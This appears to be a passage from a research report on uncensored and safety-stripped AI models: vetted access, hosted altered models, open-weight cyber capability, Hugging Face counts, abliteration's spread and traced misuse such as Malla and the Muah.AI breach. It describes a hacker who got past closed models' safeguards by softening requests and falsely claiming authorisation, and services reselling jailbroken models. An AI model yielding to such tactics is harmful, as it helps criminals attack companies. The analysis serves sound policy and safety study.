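Developers of closed models also run permissive versions of them, but choose who can use them. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, describe Mythos as a version of Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. An approved security team can therefore use Mythos 5 for work that Fable 5's filters might block. Anthropic presumably kept the safeguards on other subjects, so Mythos 5 isn't an uncensored model in the general sense.

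Anthropic had taken a similar approach with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it shared with selected defenders in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

OpenAI made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

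Government testers also get special access. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. The public versions keep those safeguards.

Vetting customers lets a developer relax a model's safeguards while keeping its other controls. Anthropic knows which organisations have Mythos 5, can watch for misuse, and can suspend a customer or change the model for everyone. It can also consider who is asking, which matters in cybersecurity because defenders and criminals often make the same requests.

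*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little apparent skill who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He claimed to be doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the request, repeated that he had permission and got the help he wanted. Investigators learned the details from files on a hijacked server he was using for his attacks.

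A closed provider's ability to monitor and ban users is of little use if the provider doesn't recognise the misuse. Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. This is a good argument for vetting, because a provider can check whether an organisation exists and has a security team, which it can't learn from a prompt.

Uren thinks trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals is hopeless. He expects open-weight models to catch up and wants governments to concentrate on better defences. Even if he is right, a delay gives defenders time to find and fix flaws.

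Vetting can also shut out people with good reasons to use a model, such as defenders who don't have access to a permissive version when an attack happens. In 2026, safeguards on leading American models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in involving OpenAI's models. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, withholding the weights for only two weeks in August 2026. The delay gave its partners time to prepare but could not make the safeguards permanent. The company acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, and Vonk reports that altered copies appeared online within days.

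### Paying for access to an altered model

Some companies sell access to models that have had safeguards removed, which they run on their own computers. On 31 August 2026, within days of Z.ai publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, an American start-up began selling access to a version with many of its safeguards removed. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes this version as intended for requests that other AI systems would decline. The start-up presents it as a tool for offensive hacking, testing AI agents and red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

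According to the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA, the service does not produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and cannot make images or video. Its operator could add more restrictions, because customers' requests pass through computers it controls. The operator could also keep records, close accounts or shut the service down.

Hosted services of this kind therefore fall between the table's categories. The model behaves like an uncensored one, but the service has the same controls as a closed model. The start-up holds these controls, and Z.ai cannot stop the service by changing its own model. The start-up may make little use of them, because a company that advertises a lack of refusals has a commercial reason to keep its rules few.

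Hosting also lets people use altered models that are too large for their own computers. Few individuals have the hardware for GLM-5.3, but anyone with an account can use a hosted version. The operator therefore has some power over its customers. If it closes someone's account, that person can still download an altered copy, but would have to rent or buy expensive computers to run it. Closing an account has much less effect if the model is small, because the customer can run it on a home computer.

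Critics quoted by SUN MEDIA worry mostly about who can get access to these models. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, fears a grey market in which companies can buy jailbroken models. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objects that American companies are selling dangerous capabilities without oversight. Customers who want to test their own defences would presumably answer that their main alternatives are a vetting process they may not pass and a model that refuses their requests.

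Such services seem to have been uncommon until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on a large service that resells access to many companies' models. He checked only that one mainstream service, so he would have missed companies that sell access directly.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Restricting a closed model does little good if people can download an equally capable one. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability, AISI matched each leading open-weight model with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. In July 2026, it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

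The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. On these, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model has to break into in 32 steps. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

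Open-weight models may therefore be further behind on long attacks than on single tasks, though AISI used fewer simulated networks and considers that evidence weaker. The networks have no active defenders, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the real gap could be slightly smaller.

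Two stronger open-weight models appeared soon afterwards. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. But on ExploitBench's full set of 41 browser flaws, it never managed to run an attacker's own code, the most serious result, while the leading models did so for 20 on average.

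GLM-5.3 came out a month later and did better on the browser flaws. In Anthropic's study, it built a complete exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. The difference could be chance, so the two models were about equally good at this task.

On another test of 100 tasks involving open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. Anthropic interprets this as evidence that open-weight models have crossed a threshold. Four successes would be weak evidence on their own, but the browser results support the same conclusion.

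In a more realistic test, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that combined them and could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. A researcher skilled enough to set up this work might have found some of the flaws anyway, so it isn't clear how much the model would help a beginner.

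Anthropic competes with open-weight developers and does not publish its own weights, so it benefits if people see open weights as dangerous. But other testers also rate GLM-5.3 highly. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and placed it about four months behind the best American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model.

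GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview but still trailed the best closed models, because Anthropic had released a stronger one by then. Baptista and Chen report that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the browser benchmark and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. These scores are much higher than 12% largely because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

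Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models differ. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index that combines several hacking tests, and finds a longer gap than CAISI does for the same model. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's analysis, estimates that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026.

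These gaps may overstate how far ahead closed models are for someone without special access. CAISI measured American models with their safeguards off, but an ordinary Anthropic customer gets Fable 5 with its filters on. For a hacking task that the filters block, an altered copy of GLM-5.3 could be more useful to that person than the stronger model.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). But a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no provider records that could link the model to the attack.

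## How many uncensored models are there, and how do they spread?

The altered copies of GLM-5.3 joined thousands of uncensored models already online. Three research groups have counted the ones on Hugging Face, and *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a fourth figure. The totals differ mainly because the counts cover different things. Most of the Hugging Face pages for these models hold compressed copies of somebody else's model, and only a few thousand hold a distinct one.

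| Source | Total | Period | How it found models | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | To 1 July 2025 | Mostly search terms, then a trained classifier | Base models, altered models, merges and compressed copies |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 | To 9 September 2025 | Search terms | Any matching repository that generates text |
| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Search terms and known makers' pages, then GPT-5 | Deliberately altered models and copies of them |
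| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Three tags | Models with any of the tags |

The two figures from 10a Labs add up to 11,635, almost the same as the total from Lin and colleagues, but this is a coincidence. The count by Lin and colleagues goes back to 2022 and includes base models that nobody altered. 10a Labs excluded models published before 2024 and looked only for deliberate removal, but its count ends eight months later. It also lists 547 merges separately, which bring its total to 12,182.

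Sokhansanj found about 3,000 fewer models than Lin and colleagues, even though he finished collecting two months later. One likely reason is that his search terms included "roleplay" but not "NSFW" (not safe for work) or "lewd", so he could have missed erotic models whose makers used only those words.

His total may still be too high for what it covers, because he did not check whether each match was uncensored. Words on his list such as "unlock" and "freed" can easily appear on the page of an ordinary model. If about 30% of his matches were false, as in the 10a Labs search, about 6,000 uncensored repositories would remain.

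Stokel-Walker does not explain where the figure of 6,500 comes from. It is the latest of the four counts but is far below the total 10a Labs had reached four months earlier. People uploaded between 879 and 1,077 uncensored models a month in early 2026, and at that rate the 10a Labs total would have reached about 16,000 by July. The 6,500 figure is probably lower because many uploaders did not use those three tags, not because the number of models fell.

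The two most detailed counts are closer together when compressed copies are left out. Lin and colleagues then count about 2,950 models, and 10a Labs counts about 4,000 if merges are included. A reasonable estimate for early 2026 is therefore a few thousand distinct uncensored models, spread over roughly 12,000 pages.

By late 2026 Hugging Face had more than three million public models of all kinds, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn report. Uncensored models would make up about 0.4% of them.

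Lin and colleagues' count misses models whose makers don't label what they did, as well as models hosted on other platforms, so they call it a lower bound. But the count also includes base models and some mistakes, which push it up, so it is not strictly a lower bound.

### How Lin and colleagues identified uncensored models

Lin and colleagues judged it impractical to find uncensored models by sending harmful requests to every model and seeing which ones answer. Each model takes at least ten minutes to install, so installing the 700,000 models on Hugging Face in mid-2024 one after another would take more than 13 years.

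Reading the model pages is quicker, but many of them do not mention safeguards at all. They more often name the model's parent and its training data. The researchers used these links to judge a model by what its maker built it from, an approach they call "guilt by association". It has five steps:

1. **Collect candidates.** The researchers gathered 17,104 models. They found 15,732 of them by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored", and the rest through the names of mainstream models, a directory and the settings of web applications. They added 1,309 datasets that these models' pages mentioned.
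2. **Draw the links.** They built a graph, which is a network of points joined by arrows. Each point is a model or a dataset, and each arrow runs from a parent to something that people made from it by training, merging, compressing, abliterating or plain copying.
3. **Describe each point in numbers.** A language model converted the text of each page, along with what it said about parents and data, into a list of 4,096 numbers. Pages with similar content get similar lists.
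4. **Label some examples.** The researchers labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored. They also labelled 171 datasets as censored, stripped of refusals, or toxic.
5. **Spread the labels.** A neural network learned from these examples how to combine each point's description with those of its neighbours, and then classified everything else.

The fifth step uses a graph attention network, which learns how much attention to give each neighbour. For a model *v*, it calculates a new description as follows:

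new(*v*) = sum over neighbours *u* of [ weight(*v*, *u*) × *W* × old(*u*) ]

Here old(*u*) is the list of numbers for neighbour *u*, and *W* is a table of numbers that the network learns and applies to every description. The model's own description goes into the sum as well. The weights come from a second formula:

weight(*v*, *u*) = exp(score(*v*, *u*)) ÷ sum over neighbours *k* of exp(score(*v*, *k*))

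The network calculates each score from the descriptions of the two points. The exponential function, exp, makes every result positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. The new description is therefore a weighted average that gives the most informative neighbours the most weight. A final layer turns it into two probabilities, one for censored and one for uncensored, and the model gets the more probable label.

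Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9, one of the researchers' examples, shows how this works. Its maker trained it from the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 on three datasets from which people had deliberately removed refusals and similar material. To simplify the arithmetic, the example below replaces each list of 4,096 numbers with a single number, where 1 means clearly uncensored and −1 means clearly censored, and sets *W* to 1. The values and scores are invented.

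| Neighbour | Value | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own page | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Dataset 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Dataset 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The last column adds up to about 0.8, well within the uncensored range, even though the model's own page contributed nothing. A keyword search of that page would have found no match and classified the model as censored.

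To measure accuracy, the researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the labelled examples, trained the network on the rest and checked its answers on the hidden ones. They compared it with simpler methods:

| Method | Accuracy on models |
|---|---|
| Keyword search of the page | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.3 reading the page | 85.4% |
| Simple spreading of labels along the links | 87.0% |
| The network, with datasets left out of the graph | 98.3% |
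| The full network | 98.9% |

The network clearly beats keyword search, but it is harder to tell how much the links contribute because the comparison does not include a classifier trained only on the page descriptions. Such a classifier might have done nearly as well, since simple label spreading, which relies on the links, reached only 87.0%.

The labelled examples were also easier to classify than most real cases, because people had openly described them as either uncensored or safety-trained. A base model, or a chat model whose maker never mentions safety, fits neither description. The 98.9% is therefore the network's accuracy on clear cases, and its accuracy on the other 14,700 or so models could be lower.

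Search terms also determined most of the network's input. The network could identify an uncensored model with an uninformative page only if that model was among the 17,104 candidates, so it mainly improved the sorting of search results.

The sorting by 10a Labs is less well supported because the company did not validate its classifier. If 5% of the repositories that GPT-5 accepted did not belong, the total would be about 600 too high, though wrongly rejected models could offset some or all of that. Both studies found that compressed copies greatly outnumber everything else, so this broad pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

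### What the download figures measure

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, or about 179 million across all 11,598 models. Ten of those models account for about 85 million downloads (47%).

| Model | Downloads (millions) | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 20.0 | Base model |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 12.0 | Mistral AI's own chat model |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 10.5 | Mistral AI's own chat model |
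| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 10.0 | Base model |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 8.5 | Base model |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 6.9 | Chat model trained from a Mistral base model |
| GPT-J-6B | 5.9 | Base model |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 5.7 | Base model |
| Pygmalion-6B | 3.0 | Role-play model trained from GPT-J |
| StarChat-β | 2.6 | Coding assistant trained from a base model |

None of the ten is safety-stripped. Five are base models, and the other five are chat, coding or role-play models that developers trained from base models. GPT-Neo-125M is so small that people probably download it mostly for experiments and software tests.

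The 179 million downloads are therefore poor evidence of demand for models with their safeguards removed. Without the top ten, the average falls to about 8,100 downloads per model, and the remaining models include more base models, such as one from the Pythia family. Most uncensored models had far fewer downloads than either average, and about 92% had 10,000 or fewer.

Such lopsided figures are normal for Hugging Face. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article about the company's summer 2026 report, says that 85.6% of public models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

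The 43.1 million downloads reported in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* are a better guide to demand for models labelled uncensored. The paper's search terms would leave out most ordinary base models, though they matched some role-play models that may still refuse requests. The true total is somewhat higher, because download figures were missing for 837 of the 8,608 repositories. For comparison, one ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

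The top ten is also out of date. No safety-stripped model had reached it by mid-2025, but a 2026 listing on Hugging Face shows one with 2.77 million downloads, enough to push StarChat-β out of tenth place. Another altered model had 656,000 downloads.

All these numbers count requests for files, not people. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that a repository can contain many files, so the platform counts requests for certain "query files" to avoid counting one download several times. A thread on the company's forum, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, adds that a request counts even if it retrieves only information about the file, not the file itself. A program that checks for updates every day could therefore add 365 downloads a year.

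Downloads of compressed copies are counted differently. Their repositories often hold the same model in several sizes, and in the most common format each file counts separately, so someone who tries three sizes to see which runs best adds three downloads. The count can also be too low, because it excludes copies fetched without requesting a query file and copies passed to a friend on a disk.

### Who makes them and who copies them

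10a Labs divides the accounts behind these models into producers, who remove the safeguards, and redistributors, who repackage the results. It found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of producers also redistribute, so the two groups together contain about 1,800 accounts.

About 61% of producers published only one uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. One of the busiest accounts published 192, and other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of them.

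Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but that one account's models have more than nine each. Without them, the average is about 1.9. The ratio could also be slightly too high because 10a Labs excluded originals from before 2024 but may have counted copies of them made later.

Copying is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies:

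- The largest made 2,905 copies, or 36%. It takes requests from the public, has had about 3,000 discussions with users, and does much of the work automatically.
- The next made 936, or 11%. It chose models by looking for words related to uncensoring in their names and descriptions.
- The third made 364, or 4%. Its owner has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and the uncensored ones seem to be incidental.

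The third account's owner claims to be on the same team as the largest account's owner, so one team may be responsible for about 40% of the copies. 10a Labs found no sign that redistributors coordinate with producers. They don't need to, because the originals are public and anyone can convert them.

Downloads are concentrated too. In the data behind *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, five accounts served 60.6% of all downloads and 20 accounts served 85.8%. The abstract gives the 60.6% figure for the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 of the 1,303, but the detailed results show that it refers to five accounts. 10a Labs repeats the 5% version and applies it to models instead of downloads.

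It is less clear how many people use the compressed copies. Sokhansanj reports that repositories labelled as quantized make up 47.5% of the total but receive only 10.1% of downloads. This seems inconsistent with his finding that the largest copying account alone served 21.5% of downloads. He treated any repository without a clear label as uncompressed, so he probably missed many compressed copies, and 10.1% is likely too low.

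### Growth since 2023

Lin and colleagues found 42 new uncensored models on Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, counting compressed copies. By the summer of 2025 growth seemed to be slowing. Sokhansanj suggested that this was because developers were releasing fewer notable models for people to alter.

The slowdown ended in late 2025, when a programmer released free software that automated abliteration, which had previously required some knowledge of how models work internally. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Producers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and published about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

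The software accounted for roughly 54% of originals in early 2026, or about 180 a month. The remaining 155 or so exceed the earlier average of 89, so automation does not explain the whole increase. The software could have added fewer than 180 models a month, because some of its users would otherwise have removed refusals by another method. Makers also often tag these models with the software's name, which may make them easier for researchers to find.

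Automation also brought in new people, and the number of producers grew from about 640 to 1,055. About 49% of those who used the software stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used retraining.

The models that people start from have also changed. In the first quarter of 2024, only 1% of new uncensored repositories were based on Chinese models, according to 10a Labs. The share reached 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Over the whole period, 38% of repositories were based on Chinese models and 57% on Western ones.

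Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for about 80% of the Chinese share. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found a similar shift with different data. Qwen models were the starting point for 16.6% of its uncensored repositories before March 2025 and 32.1% afterwards. Meta's Llama was still the most common starting point overall.

Availability is a simpler explanation for this pattern than weaker safeguards, and the one that 10a Labs favours. People adapt Qwen for many purposes, and 凤凰网 reports more than 170,000 models built on it. The pattern does not show that people prefer Chinese models because their safeguards are weaker, and in the tests described earlier, unaltered Qwen models refused more often than Llama did. Among the most prolific producers, one took 61% of its starting models from Chinese families, while two others took 83% and 69% from Western ones. The figures describe where the original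 models came from, not where the people who altered them live.

### Why deleting an original leaves its copies

To make a compressed copy, a redistributor downloads the original weights, compresses them and uploads the new files to a separate account. The new page may link to the original, but if the original disappears, the copy still works and people can download it, merge it or copy it again.

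If the producer with 192 originals deleted them all, about 1,800 compressed copies would remain on other people's accounts. The full-precision weights might be hard to find, but someone with a home computer would probably have chosen a compressed version anyway.

10a Labs concludes that removing originals does not meaningfully reduce availability. This is convincing for popular models but less so for obscure ones. The number of copies varies widely around the average of 2.4, and the company does not report how many originals have none. Deleting an original with no copies could leave it available only from people who had already downloaded it.

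A few accounts make most of the compressed copies, so removing one of them can eliminate many copies at once. The account with 936 copies, about 11% of the known total, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says that these copies persist elsewhere but does not show how many. Other redistributors may have had versions of the same models, and they could make new copies from any originals that survive.

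Copies also spread beyond Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting platforms for the same account and model names and found 3,826 of their 11,598 models, or 33%, on at least one. OpenCSG had 2,473 and ModelScope had 1,670, while the other three had 162 between them. Smaller platforms often copy Hugging Face's models to build up their own collections, so they may have copied some of these without specifically choosing uncensored models.

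The 33% includes base models, so it does not measure how many safety-stripped models have spread. It also leaves out renamed copies. Even so, deleting a model from Hugging Face would not remove copies on OpenCSG or ModelScope, whose operators would have to find and delete them. No platform can delete the copies on people's own computers, and anyone who has one can upload it again under another name.

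## What are uncensored models used for, and how much harm can be traced to them?

Researchers can't observe what people do with uncensored models on their own computers, so they infer it from model pages, applications, criminal forums and occasional leaks. These sources suggest that people mostly use the models for general chat and sexual fiction. They also show people looking for help with crimes, but most of that evidence consists of requests, advertisements and boasts. Little of it connects an uncensored model to a completed crime.

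### What makers say their models are for

Lin and colleagues searched the pages of the 11,598 uncensored models in their study for words that describe a purpose, then sorted the models into ten groups. A model can belong to several groups. They checked 100 models by hand and found that 93 were sorted correctly.

| Declared purpose | Models | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
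| Sexual role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Sexual storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful and insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

The researchers call all ten groups "malicious functionalities", including medical advice. They also list sexual role-play among the cybercriminal activities they study, without separating lawful fiction for adults from depictions of abuse, so the same total can include an erotic novelist's writing aid and a malware generator. The "Self-harm and mental health" group is especially hard to interpret, since it could include both a model that encourages self-harm and one meant for talking to someone in distress.

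About three quarters of the models are compressed copies, so a role-play model that many people have compressed counts many times. A keyword search also doesn't distinguish a page that offers violent content from one that warns about it. But sexual role-play outnumbers offensive cybersecurity by more than eight to one, and these problems probably don't explain a gap that large.

### What people build with them

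Lin and colleagues searched seven online directories for web services that run on uncensored models and collected 853 applications advertised as uncensored. They narrowed these to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text, and could identify the models behind 65. Of those, 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model.

Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of the 52. Fifteen offered general uncensored chat, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered sexual storytelling. Some offered more than one of these. Two of the seven directories list only sexual chatbots, which probably inflated the share of role-play.

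The researchers classified 43 of the 52 services as malicious. Only ten of these offered hacking or malicious code, so the other 33 were counted solely for sexual role-play or storytelling. Some of that material is much more serious than adult fiction, since 29 of the 37 role-play services included characters that people could use to act out child sexual abuse.

The services' developers seem to take model makers' descriptions seriously. In about 85% of the malicious services, they picked models whose declared purposes matched what the service offered. But 37 of the 52 services also let customers choose a censored or closed model, so a harmful reply from one of them did not necessarily come from an uncensored model.

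Lin and colleagues also searched GitHub and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. Two reviewers judged 14 of them malicious, of which 11 were for sexual role-play and three for sexual storytelling. They considered most of the rest benign, including document processors, voice assistants and programs for private chat.

The paper's abstract refers to "hundreds of malicious applications", but its figures show only 57 (43 web services and 14 GitHub projects). The total reaches the hundreds only if it includes applications that the researchers did not classify as malicious.

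Lin and colleagues also searched three criminal forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted applications, including some of the web services already counted. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the criminal chatbots on sale. The listings are evidence of interest in uncensored models on criminal forums, but they don't show how many readers followed the advice.

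### Why one study found 6% and another 25%

10a Labs classified 411 of 1,643 GitHub applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The equivalent figure from Lin and colleagues is 6%.

Hacking tools probably explain much of the difference. Sexual role-play and storytelling make up 5.6% of the applications that 10a Labs found, close to the 6% in the earlier study. But 10a Labs also found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, while Lin and colleagues reported no malicious hacking projects on GitHub. Even if 10a Labs counted all of these applications as malicious, at least 53 of the 411 it labeled malicious must be of other kinds, such as general chatbots.

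Its definition is broad enough to allow that. It covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe almost anything a censored model would refuse to write. 10a Labs also relied on an unvalidated AI classifier here, whereas Lin and colleagues had two people review each project and agree on the answer.

Lin and colleagues searched for the names of uncensored models. 10a Labs also used application terms and topic tags, included programs that only recommend an uncensored model, and collected data for about eight months longer, during a period of rapid growth.

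10a Labs describes the remaining 75% as "ambiguous" because they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. Even a document processor could fall into this group. The 25% figure does not measure criminal use, since a hacking tool can belong to a criminal or to a tester with permission. Many of the projects are obscure. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, or roughly seven each.

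### Criminal services mostly used commercial models

*Malla*, the 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, examined criminal AI services more directly, covering 14 services sold on underground markets and 198 public projects on two platforms for building chatbots. The table combines its findings on the models behind all 212.

| Model behind the service or project | Number |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude | 199 |
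| OpenAI's Davinci models | 3 |
| Uncensored open-weight models | 3 |
| Not identified | 7 |

The study counts the Davinci models as uncensored. Even so, only six of the 212, or about 3%, are known to have used an uncensored model. The other known cases relied on commercial models, usually with a jailbreak.

This comparison may overstate how dominant commercial models were. The 198 public projects came from platforms that let users pick mainstream models from a menu, so choosing GPT-3.5 took almost no effort. Among the 14 services for sale, the researchers identified seven models. Three were GPT-3.5, three were Davinci and one was an uncensored open-weight model. The data also come from 2023, before abliteration and before open-weight models could do much serious hacking.

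Some sellers still seem to work this way. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a subscription chatbot marketed to criminals in August 2026 with a promise of "no filters, no guardrails". Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that the service resold jailbroken access to Grok, xAI's closed model.

"Uncensored" can therefore be a sales claim, and some sellers provide nothing. The *Malla* researchers paid for three services and never received access. One of those sellers had taken in about $28,000 in cryptocurrency in under two months, and other buyers also complained that they never got access. At least some of the people who lost money to these services were would-be criminals.

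The services that worked were often poor. *Malla* reports how often each service returned code when asked for malware, how often that code compiled (meaning a computer could accept it as a valid program), and how often the service produced a readable phishing email.

| Model behind the service | Returned code | Code compiled | Readable phishing email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored open-weight model, one service | 90% | 21% | 87% |
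| Davinci, three services | 89–100% | 52–65% | 87–100% |
| GPT-3.5, three services | 14–78% | 5–67% | 0–50% |

The open-weight model nearly always answered, but only about a fifth of its replies contained code that compiled. The best GPT-3.5 service answered less often but produced working code three times as often. The open-weight model outperformed all three GPT-3.5 services at writing phishing emails, where good grammar matters more than technical skill.

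Code that compiles can still fail as an attack. The researchers collected 50 attempts to exploit two known software flaws. Of these, 22 compiled, but none worked. They then tried 39 compiled attacks on a training program with simple, deliberate flaws. Seven succeeded, all from services running on GPT-3.5.

The AI-written phishing emails also performed poorly. In a test with 83 adults in the United States, participants recognised 78% of them, compared with 69% of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 existed. Models have improved so much since 2023 that these results are a poor guide to what a criminal could do now.

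The researchers also looked for the services' output in real attacks. They compared it with 71 phishing emails and 36,343 phishing web pages collected since November 2022, and found no close match. They also searched VirusTotal, a large malware-checking service, for the malicious code the services had generated, and found no reports of it. But a language model can word the same email in many ways, and the VirusTotal search could find only identical files, so these checks could have missed real harm.

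### Muah.AI

The companion website Muah.AI is one of the best-documented cases of an uncensored model in a service linked to serious abuse. It lets people chat with an AI girlfriend or boyfriend and generate pictures of them. Lin and colleagues identified two of its text models as renamed, compressed copies of uncensored open-weight models. Its paid plans cost between $19.99 and $99.99 a month, and the more expensive ones added models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1.

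In September 2024, a hacker stole the "AI girlfriend" site's database. The hacker told 404 Media that the site was "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together" (*Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*). The stolen data linked users' prompts to their email addresses, many of which seemed to contain real names. In many cases, users had tried to create chatbots that would act out the sexual abuse of children.

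*Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024), an entry on the leak-checking service Have I Been Pwned, reports 1.9 million exposed email addresses. Lin and colleagues put the site's active users at just over 14,000, based on its discussion server. An address may belong to someone who signed up once and never returned, and many customers may never have joined the server. Neither figure measures how many people asked for abusive material.

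It is also unclear how much of the abuse involved a language model. 404 Media describes prompts for chatbots, but Have I Been Pwned, which Hunt runs, describes prompts for generating images, which requires a different kind of model. In *Weekly Update 421*, Hunt described abuse material as rampant on the AI site, but added that the data might show only requests for such images. If most of the prompts were for images, removing the AI site's uncensored text models would not have solved the worst of the problem.

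Hunt's qualification matters because a request does not prove that the system fulfilled it. Kotaku's *AI Companion Site Hacked, Data Reveals Users Trying To Simulate Child Abuse* also says users were trying and only "possibly succeeding". The *Muah.AI* page from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, goes further. It refers to reports that leaked chat histories indicated people were using the service to create child sexual abuse material.

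The site had rules against this. Its administrator said that moderators deleted all child-related chatbots from its public gallery and discussion groups, but Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024) disputes this. The administrator also blamed the attack on competitors in the "uncensored AI industry". Lin and colleagues found that the site had begun removing abusive characters, but that some users got round the rules by presenting such characters as adults.

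Muah.AI ran the models on its own computers, so it could have screened every request before it reached a model. Screening was more important with an uncensored model, which was less likely to refuse. People outside the company know about the requests only because of the breach. If someone had made the same requests on a home computer, there would have been no central database for a hacker to steal.

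### Other reports of criminal use

According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, the security company UpGuard spent 24 hours collecting prompts leaking from poorly secured AI systems. Three of the systems were running role-play with invented characters. The role-play on two of them was openly sexual, and some scenarios involved sex with children. The prompts alone do not show whether the models were uncensored.

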